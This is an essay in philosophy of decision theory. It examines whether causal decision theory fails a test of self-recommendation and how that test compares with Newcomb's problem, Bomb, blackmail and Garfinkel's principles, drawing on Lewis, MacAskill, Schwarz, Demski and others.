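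Judging a theory by its results is a different test from judging it by its own advice, and a theory can pass one and fail the other. When the prediction is made before the agent is born, CDT never recommends replacing itself, but its followers end up poorer than one-boxers. A rule that chose well between boxes but badly between rules could make its followers rich while recommending that they replace it. A test by results needs someone outside the theory to decide which problems count, what to hold fixed and when to start. A test by the theory's own advice avoids most of these decisions because it uses the theory's own probabilities and formula. But it shows only that two pieces of the theory's advice conflict, not which one is mistaken. Bensinger considers the lost utility the main argument against CDT and treats self-consistency as secondary.

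### Inductive methods that recommend themselves

In 1971, Lewis proposed a similar test in epistemology for inductive methods, which are rules for getting from evidence to probabilities. A person can use an inductive method to estimate the accuracy of various methods, including the one they are using. Lewis calls a method "immodest" if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Someone who wants accuracy and trusts a method that isn't immodest has reason to switch to a rival that the method rates as more accurate. The same reasoning applies to each new method until they reach an immodest one, so Lewis concludes that stable trust requires immodesty.

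Whether a method passes depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose someone is 70% confident of rain and considers adopting a confidence of $x$. If the penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the distance from the truth (1 if it rains, 0 if it doesn't), the expected penalty is

$$0.7(1-x)^2 + 0.3x^2$$

Suppose a person is 70% confident in a claim, and the penalty for holding confidence $x$ is the squared distance between $x$ and the truth value (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). The expected penalty is lowest at $x = 0.7$, where it is 0.21, so the person expects to do best by keeping their present confidence. If the penalty is the distance itself, the expected penalty is 0.42 at $x = 0.7$ but only 0.3 at $x = 1$, so the person would rather be certain. Many epistemologists blame the second measure for this, not the person's confidence.

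Adam Elga defended a related requirement in 2010, using the example of a magazine that reviews both toasters and other magazines. If it recommends one toaster, and also recommends following a rival magazine that favors a different one, readers can't take all of its advice. Elga concludes that a fundamental method for forming beliefs can't coherently recommend a competitor that conflicts with it.

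CDT's advice isn't inconsistent in quite the way the magazine's is, because CDT answers two different questions (which rule to install this afternoon and how many boxes to take tomorrow), while the magazine gives two answers to the question of which toaster to buy. Still, an agent that successfully installs a one-boxing rule won't take both boxes, so it can't do everything that is rational according to CDT. Parfit considers this objection too. The man with the robber in his house also can't avoid acting irrationally, since he must either fail to take the drug or act under its influence. Parfit concludes that an acceptable theory can put people in such a position.

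The cases also differ in what a change of method does. Adopting a rival forecast of rain because the evidence favors it doesn't affect the weather, but installing a one-boxing rule affects what is in the box. When a change of belief has effects of its own, self-recommendation can also fail in epistemology. Suppose an examiner will teach a student the answers to a thousand questions if a brain scan tonight shows that the student is certain, for no reason, that a particular coin landed heads. The student would have more accurate beliefs overall by becoming certain. But this benefit is not evidence about the coin, and it doesn't show that the student's rules for weighing evidence are wrong.

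Lewis's reason therefore also applies to decision procedures, but not obviously to criteria. An agent that expects to meet predictors can't stably trust CDT as a procedure. But it can believe that CDT is correct about which choices are rational without relying on CDT to make them.

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, draws a different parallel with epistemology. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Greene proposes that a decision is rational if it comes from a process that tends to produce whatever is valuable, given what the agent believes. But a reliabilist wouldn't count the thousand answers in favor of the student's certainty about the coin, because the relevant output is the belief about the coin. The corresponding outputs of a decision procedure are acts, and according to CDT, the million dollars is not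 an effect of taking one box. For the parallel to support one-boxing, Greene has to count everything that results from having the procedure, including what a predictor does when it discovers that procedure.

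## Does the criterion beg the question?

Someone can accept that a correct theory should recommend itself and still think critics have rigged the test against CDT. The critics apply CDT before the prediction, when its advice counts most against it. They need some way to exclude silly rules that recommend themselves, and they decide which predictors count as fair. They also rank self-recommendation above a principle many people find more obvious: it is irrational to do what one knows will make things worse.

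### When the agent chooses its rule

If a predictor examines the agent at noon, a CDT agent would pay up to \$979,000 at 11 a.m. to become a one-boxer, and up to \$1,000 at 1 p.m. to avoid becoming one. So a CDT agent choosing a decision rule would reject CDT in the morning but keep it in the afternoon. Critics emphasize the morning verdict, but a causal theorist can ask why, since the agent is no better informed then and the afternoon verdict concerns the situation it is actually in when it faces the boxes.

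A critic of CDT can answer that the test doesn't favor either time. It requires a correct theory to recommend itself whenever the agent might choose a rule, and CDT fails at 11 a.m. But causal theorists think the best rule to install depends on what installing it would cause. Because that changes at noon, they have no reason to expect the same rule to be best all day.

Pettigrew gives a general reason for thinking the test is neutral. Appeals to intuition tend to end in stalemate. Arguments that a theory loses money in some sequence of choices show only that it does badly in that case, and it might do better elsewhere to make up for it. Weighing the good results against the bad is the kind of problem a decision theory is supposed to solve. Pettigrew therefore uses each theory to weigh its own results, so that nobody can object that the standard comes from a rival theory.

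CDT's good results elsewhere give the agent no reason to keep it at 11 a.m., because the agent can install a rule that copies CDT except when it faces later predictors. If the rewrite costs \$10, CDT recommends it whenever the chance of meeting the noon predictor is above 10/979,000, or about 1 in 98,000. But CDT's formula doesn't specify when the agent should weigh its options, and the result depends on the timing.

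Meacham's cohesive decision theory ranks strategies by the agent's initial credences rather than current ones, so he has to defend that choice explicitly. He accuses those who favor current credences of assuming the standard theory, but this objection gives no positive reason to prefer initial credences.

Meacham admits that using an agent's first credences rather than its last seems arbitrary. He prefers the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence, and also mentions Dennis Whitcomb's suggestion of using those of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. He ultimately defends the theory on the grounds that its advice is plausible. That defense gives the earlier standpoint no authority of its own, so we still have to compare intuitions about cases.

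In the counterfactual mugging, it is hard to find another source of authority. The agent has made no promise or plan to pay. One can argue that paying does better on average, but a critic can call this circular because the average counts a possibility the agent has since ruled out.

A defender could argue that we study decision theory to guide our later choices, and that we are thinking about the mugging now, before Omega has tossed a coin for us, when paying is the better policy. But this is a reason to become someone who pays, and a causal theorist can agree with it as long as Omega's prediction is still to come. It doesn't give someone who has just seen tails, and had never thought about the matter before, a reason to pay.

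A variant that LessWrong contributors call the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma avoids the average. Omega asks for \$10 however the coin lands, and gives the agent \$100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +\$90 | +\$90 |
| Pay only after heads | −\$10 | +\$100 |
| Pay only after tails | +\$100 | −\$10 |
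| Never pay | \$0 | \$0 |

An agent that never pays ends up \$90 poorer than one that always pays, whichever way the coin lands. The critic can therefore no longer object that the comparison relies on a possibility the agent has ruled out. But a causal theorist can still refuse to pay, because after heads, paying costs \$10 and has no effect on the \$100, which depends on what the agent would have done after tails. The case has the same structure as a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, so a causal theorist who defects in that dilemma will see no reason to pay.

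An essay that Clifton coauthored points out that arguments from certain loss show that a person's behavior should fit some prior and utility function, but don't determine what procedure the person should use to make decisions. So even if the lost \$90 counts against never paying, it doesn't follow that the agent should choose by consulting its earlier probabilities.

### Rules that pass too easily

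Any decision rule R, however bad, has a variant that is reflectively stable in the strict sense. A follower of this variant, Stubborn R, keeps their present rule whenever they could replace it, and otherwise does what R prescribes. They will therefore never approve a different kind of successor, even if R is the rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected utility. The theorem for UDT 1.1 establishes only the weaker property of reflective consistency, so this absurd rule does better than UDT 1.1 if the two are judged by stability alone.

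The argument against CDT assumes that a general theory applies to the choice of a rule as it does to any other choice. Enforcing this requirement would exclude Stubborn R, which treats the choice of a rule as a special case, but it would still admit some terrible rules. Suppose an agent ranks whole policies by its prior, as UDT 1.1 does, but follows the one with the lowest expected utility. Before the usual Newcomb's problem, it plans to take both boxes, because the expected payoff is \$11,000, compared with \$990,000 for taking one. Under the same fairness assumption, the proof that UDT 1.1 has no reason to rewrite itself also works for this agent, because any policy it could reach by rewriting itself has an equally bad counterpart that it can follow without a rewrite.

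Passing the test shows only that a decision theory's advice about which theory to adopt is consistent with its other advice. It doesn't show that any of the advice is good, just as the stability of a paperclip maximizer's goal doesn't show that paperclips are worth making.

A theory that philosophers take seriously can also pass the test while making its followers miserable. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who knows that having children would ruin their life. They think their father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and they would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, the father would probably have had none. Under FDT, this person should therefore have children, while a CDT agent in the same position has none and is happier. The FDT agent doesn't want to switch to CDT before choosing, because if the father had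 the same opportunity, a recommendation to switch would also have threatened the agent's existence.

Pettigrew uses the test only to shorten the list of candidates. Demski takes a similar position in comments on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He allows that FDT might not be the only reflectively stable theory, but says CDT and EDT clearly aren't stable. He also says that CDT and EDT agents would choose FDT over their own theories for many later problems. This is true if these three theories are the only options, but a CDT agent that can install any rule prefers son-of-CDT.

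Pettigrew holds that no self-undermining theory can be correct. If that is true and extends to Newcomb's problem, CDT is incorrect. Meacham treats failure more leniently, as a demerit that the most plausible theory overall could still have. On his view, we need to compare CDT's failure with the faults of theories that pass.

### Which problems are fair?

The fairness assumption that critics of CDT rely on usually requires a problem to reward agents only for what they do or would do. Including "would do" allows Newcomb's problem to count as fair, since its predictor responds to a choice the agent hasn't made yet. A causal theorist may suspect that counting it as fair already assumes agents control more than CDT allows.

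It doesn't assume this if the agent chooses its rule before the prediction. A CDT agent can accept that the predictor will respond to what it would do, because its choice of rule will cause that response. The assumption becomes contentious when people use it to compare agents already standing in front of the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does at least as well as its rivals when agents have accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on their behavior in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz objects that "depends" can mean different things:

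| What "depends" means | Is Newcomb's problem fair? | Theory favored |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior is evidence about the outcome | Yes | EDT |
| The behavior influences the outcome, and nothing outside the agent's control does | No, because what is already in the box also matters | CDT |
| The outcome varies with the output of the agent's decision procedure | Yes | FDT |

Schwarz concludes that there is no independent standard by which FDT always outperforms the other theories in fair problems. MacAskill agrees, because each side claims to get the most expected utility but they disagree about what expected utility is.

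Demski concedes that Yudkowsky and Soares should have given a precise definition of fairness, and suggests using games with a single player. A tree shows every point where chance or the player moves, and a strategy specifies what the player does at every point where it is their turn. Demski says unfair problems can't arise in this setting. UDT picks the strategy with the best expected payoff from the start of the game. CDT in effect also requires the strategy to be best from every later point onward. Supporters of UDT and CDT can therefore agree that a game is fair and still disagree about how to play it.

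How one draws the tree also matters. One could represent the prediction as an earlier move by the same player, who can't tell the two moves apart. The player's choice then causes the box to be filled. A causal theorist will say this is a different problem unless the predictor simulates the agent.

It can also be hard to tell whether a predictor is responding to what an agent would do. MacAskill imagines a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes here, because the predictor responds to the agent's nationality. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT rarely recommends one-boxing, even though that advice was meant to motivate the theory. Demski doubts that one-boxing is right with such a weak predictor, but adds that the link between an agent's choice and the prediction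 could be partial. For example, one Scot in ten might have read a fairy tale that affects how they choose, so that if one of them chose differently, the other readers would too.

MacAskill also imagines making a simple physical process more and more like a predictor. At some point a tiny change must switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one, which he finds implausible. Demski replies that every theory that maximizes something has such switching points. Suppose that taking one box would raise the chance of the million by $d$, in whatever sense of "would" FDT uses. One-boxing is then worth $1{,}000{,}000d - 1{,}000$ more than two-boxing. The advice switches at $d = 0.001$, where the two options are equally good, so near that point little depends on which one FDT recommends. This is a good answer if $d$ can rise gradually, but FDT has no general method for calculating $d$.

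A causal theorist might still say that Newcomb's predictor penalizes agents for using CDT, much as the alphabetical predictor penalizes them for calculating. But unlike the alphabetical predictor, Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who takes one box, however they reach that decision. This may not satisfy causal theorists, because an agent can't both follow CDT and take one box. They could propose a stricter condition, under which nobody responds to an agent's dispositions at all.

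A fairness assumption that favors causal theorists would exclude Newcomb's problem, but not Satan's Apple, where nobody predicts anything and Eve's own acts cause her expulsion. CDT's followers take every piece of the apple, even though CDT ranks a strategy of stopping after a hundred pieces higher. The argument against CDT can therefore still work under this assumption, but it then relies on an infinite series of choices.

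### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is Bomb. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty and costs \$100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box it would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. If the simulation took Left, the predictor put nothing there. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying that it had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, otherwise has a happy life, and will never face another prediction, so it has no reputation to protect.

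CDT and EDT recommend Right, while FDT recommends Left even though the agent can see the bomb. Let $D$ be the cost of burning to death, in dollars. The table compares what an agent would do on seeing a bomb.

| | Expected cost before the prediction | Cost once the bomb is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $10^{-24}D$ | $D$ |
| Take Right | About \$100 | \$100 |

Beforehand, Left is better unless dying is worse than losing $10^{26}$ dollars, roughly a trillion times the world economy's yearly output. Once the bomb is visible, taking Left means dying to save \$100.

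MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring should perform the act that brings the most. The agent in Bomb meets this condition if it is certain about what it sees, so FDT violates the principle.

Under Garfinkel's similar principle, "Don't Make Things Worse", it is never rational to make a decision that would definitely make things worse. If "worse" refers only to what the decision causes, this principle covers more cases than MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply because the agent is uncertain what the opaque box contains. But taking one box definitely leaves the agent \$1,000 worse off than taking both. EDT satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs, but it recommends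 taking one box here, so it violates "Don't Make Things Worse".

One commenter on MacAskill's essay asks what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, what the real agent does on seeing a bomb has no effect on the prediction, and UDT recommends Right. The conflict arises only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* therefore specifies that the predictor considers what the agent would do in exactly this situation.

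An agent that sees the bomb might then be the simulation. An unselfish simulated agent would take Left to save the original agent \$100. A selfish one could reason that nothing matters if it is a simulation, and that it should avoid the bomb if it is real. The commenter points out that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utilities apply to whole histories of the world and don't mark which person is "me". This may be a serious limitation if people have such values. Another commenter replies that even a selfish person would have committed to Left before opening their eyes. The first answers that the person made no such commitment, and the second agrees that Right would then be rational.

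The horror of the outcome may also distort our judgment. Many people would refuse to press a button that paid \$100 and had a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning them to death, although they take much larger risks every day. One commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a \$1,000 fine. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, taking Left as a policy then costs \$10 on average, and taking Right costs \$99. An agent that sees the fine and takes Left still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, but its choice no longer looks insane.

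Several commenters also question Guaranteed Payoffs, because it tells a rescued hitchhiker not to pay the driver. Another, who works at MIRI, describes a bet on a fair coin. A good predictor stakes \$2 against the agent's \$1, but will pay only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent that would pay expects to gain 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = \$0.50. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs expects to gain nothing, because it would refuse to pay once it had lost. These examples won't persuade someone who already accepts that rational agents do badly in such cases, but they show that the principle is more controversial than it first appears.

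### Does a problem include how the agent got there?

Demski thinks Bomb seems to refute FDT only because the story begins too late. He argues that every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction", and that we should judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction. For Bomb, this includes the predictor's error rate. If a trillion trillion agents who would take Left went through the process, about one would burn and the rest would save \$100. Demski compares the unlucky one to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then complains that the bet was irrational.

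The comparison isn't quite right, because the gambler bets before the dice fall, whereas the agent in Bomb chooses after seeing the bomb. A closer analogy would be a gambler who can still withdraw the stake after seeing the dice. Demski can reply that nobody would offer such good odds to a gambler who would withdraw. That explains why it is good to be the kind of gambler who doesn't withdraw, but causal theorists already accept this.

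MacAskill objects to judging choices by a prior at all. If someone used to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both kinds and found that they prefer hummus, they should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees, but points out that UDT also chooses hummus, because the best policy according to the prior is to take whichever sandwich one turns out to like. UDT ignores new information only when responding to it would do badly according to the prior.

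This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, where UDT's advice does differ from what the agent's present information supports. Demski acknowledges that the two sides have different conceptions of a decision problem. If we had said only that Left is certain death and Right costs \$100, CDT and EDT would treat this as the same problem as Bomb, but FDT would treat it as a very different one. The demand for a construction is therefore reasonable if we are comparing agents. But it doesn't show that we should judge an agent's choice by the construction once the agent knows the result, and anyone who assumes we should has assumed much of what updateless theorists want to prove.

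*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that one-boxing follows once we assume that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. But causal theorists can accept this shared dependence and still deny that it matters to what the agent should do.

Schwarz makes the same complaint as MacAskill, with a blackmail example. Someone is being blackmailed over a secret that would ruin them if published. They can keep it secret by paying \$1, and they are certain that nothing like this will happen again. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. FDT advises refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

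Schwarz adds that whether FDT agents do better depends on how one measures success. Among people who have already received the threat, those who follow CDT do much better. FDT agents may do better over a lifetime, because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that the lifetime comparison makes sense, but thinks a better test is how a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however they came about. By that measure, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He says he can't prove that this test is the right one either.

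### Two principles that no theory can satisfy together

Garfinkel uses a version of Bomb with a larger reward. Omega puts \$1 million in a transparent box if it predicts that the agent will open it, and a bomb if it predicts that the agent won't. Omega errs once in a trillion cases. He thinks it would be deeply irrational to open a box that visibly contains a bomb, but that it could be rational, before the prediction, to take a pill that would make one open it.

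These judgments conflict with a principle Garfinkel calls "No Self-Effacement", which holds that if agents should commit to a procedure according to the correct criterion, that procedure will never produce an irrational act. He claims that no criterion can satisfy both this principle and "Don't Make Things Worse".

The transparent boxes show why. Suppose the predictor is infallible and hasn't yet examined the agent. The agent can either keep choosing rationally or install a rule of taking one box whatever it sees. Suppose also that "Don't Make Things Worse" is true.

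1. If both boxes are full, taking only one definitely leaves the agent \$1,000 worse off, so it is irrational.
2. An agent that will choose rationally would therefore take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so the agent gets \$1,000.
3. Installing the one-boxing rule would get it \$1,000,000 for certain. Not installing it would definitely make things worse, so the rational choice is to install it.
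4. By "No Self-Effacement", everything the installed rule does is then rational, including taking one box when both are full. This contradicts step 1.

If the predictor can make mistakes, not installing the rule is only very likely to make things worse. Step 3 then needs the further assumption that it is rational to accept an extremely favorable gamble. Stubborn CDT can avoid the contradiction in that case, but only by turning the gamble down. The theories discussed so far each violate at least one of the principles:

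| | Does it satisfy "Don't Make Things Worse"? | Does it satisfy "No Self-Effacement"? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Yes | No, before Newcomb's prediction |
| EDT | No, in the ordinary Newcomb's problem | No, before transparent boxes |
| Son-of-CDT | No, with predictors that examine it after the change | Yes |
| UDT 1.1 | No, in Bomb | Yes, in fair problems |

Garfinkel keeps "Don't Make Things Worse" and gives up "No Self-Effacement", because the first seems much more obvious to him. MacAskill reaches a similar position by applying CDT to everything, including acts and character. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can then be the right act, even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates. MacAskill sees no paradox in judging the act of cooperating irrational and the disposition to cooperate rational, because an act and a disposition are different things.

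A participant in Garfinkel's exchange with Bensinger doubts that the intuition against making things worse supports CDT so clearly. To the participant, it also sounds right that a decision that definitely makes things worse is not good policy, or that a rational person would not make it. The participant argues that people notice how these claims differ from Garfinkel's only after thinking about cases like Newcomb's problem. If the original intuition covered policies and people as well as acts, CDT satisfies only part of it, because CDT tells agents to adopt rules that will sometimes make things worse. Garfinkel replies that his own intuition is specifically about acts, and that he feels little pull toward a principle against committing to such rules.

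Bensinger would give up the principle "Don't Make Things Worse". He suggests that it appeals to us because we imagine we can escape our own decision procedure at the last moment. Suppose someone resolves to take one transparent box, finds it empty because of a rare error, and takes both. They may feel that they have escaped their procedure, but they were following a two-boxing rule all along, and a good predictor would usually have noticed. This is a fair warning about how hard it is to become a one-boxer. But it doesn't show that the person in front of the empty box is wrong to take the \$1,000, and a causal theorist can accept everything Bensinger says about prediction.

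Schwarz suggests reducing the disadvantages of keeping CDT by changing what agents care about. If an agent cares as much about its twin's prison sentence as about its own, cooperating is at least as good for it as defecting, whatever the twin does. An agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such agents get many of the benefits of commitment while following CDT, so they have less reason to rewrite themselves. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

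Another option is to give up the idea that one criterion is correct. The participant who questioned Garfinkel's intuition compares the situation to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can have all of a certain set of attractive properties. Few people conclude from this that one voting system must still be the true one. If both sides agree that CDT never makes things worse and that UDT is better as a general policy, they may have nothing left to disagree about.

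Garfinkel thinks it is usually more natural to drop one of the conflicting properties. Someone who believes a politician is both incompetent and successfully carrying out an elaborate secret plan should give up one of these beliefs rather than conclude that the politician doesn't exist. The other participant answers that we have independent evidence that the politician exists, but none that there is a single correct criterion of rationality. Garfinkel accepts that there might not be one.

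If we gave up on a single criterion, the charge of begging the question would be less serious, because we would not have to reject one principle in favor of the other. We could still ask which rule to install, which agent to build and which act has the best effects, and the answers could differ. But someone in MacAskill's bomb case has to take one of the boxes, and would have to decide which answer to act on.
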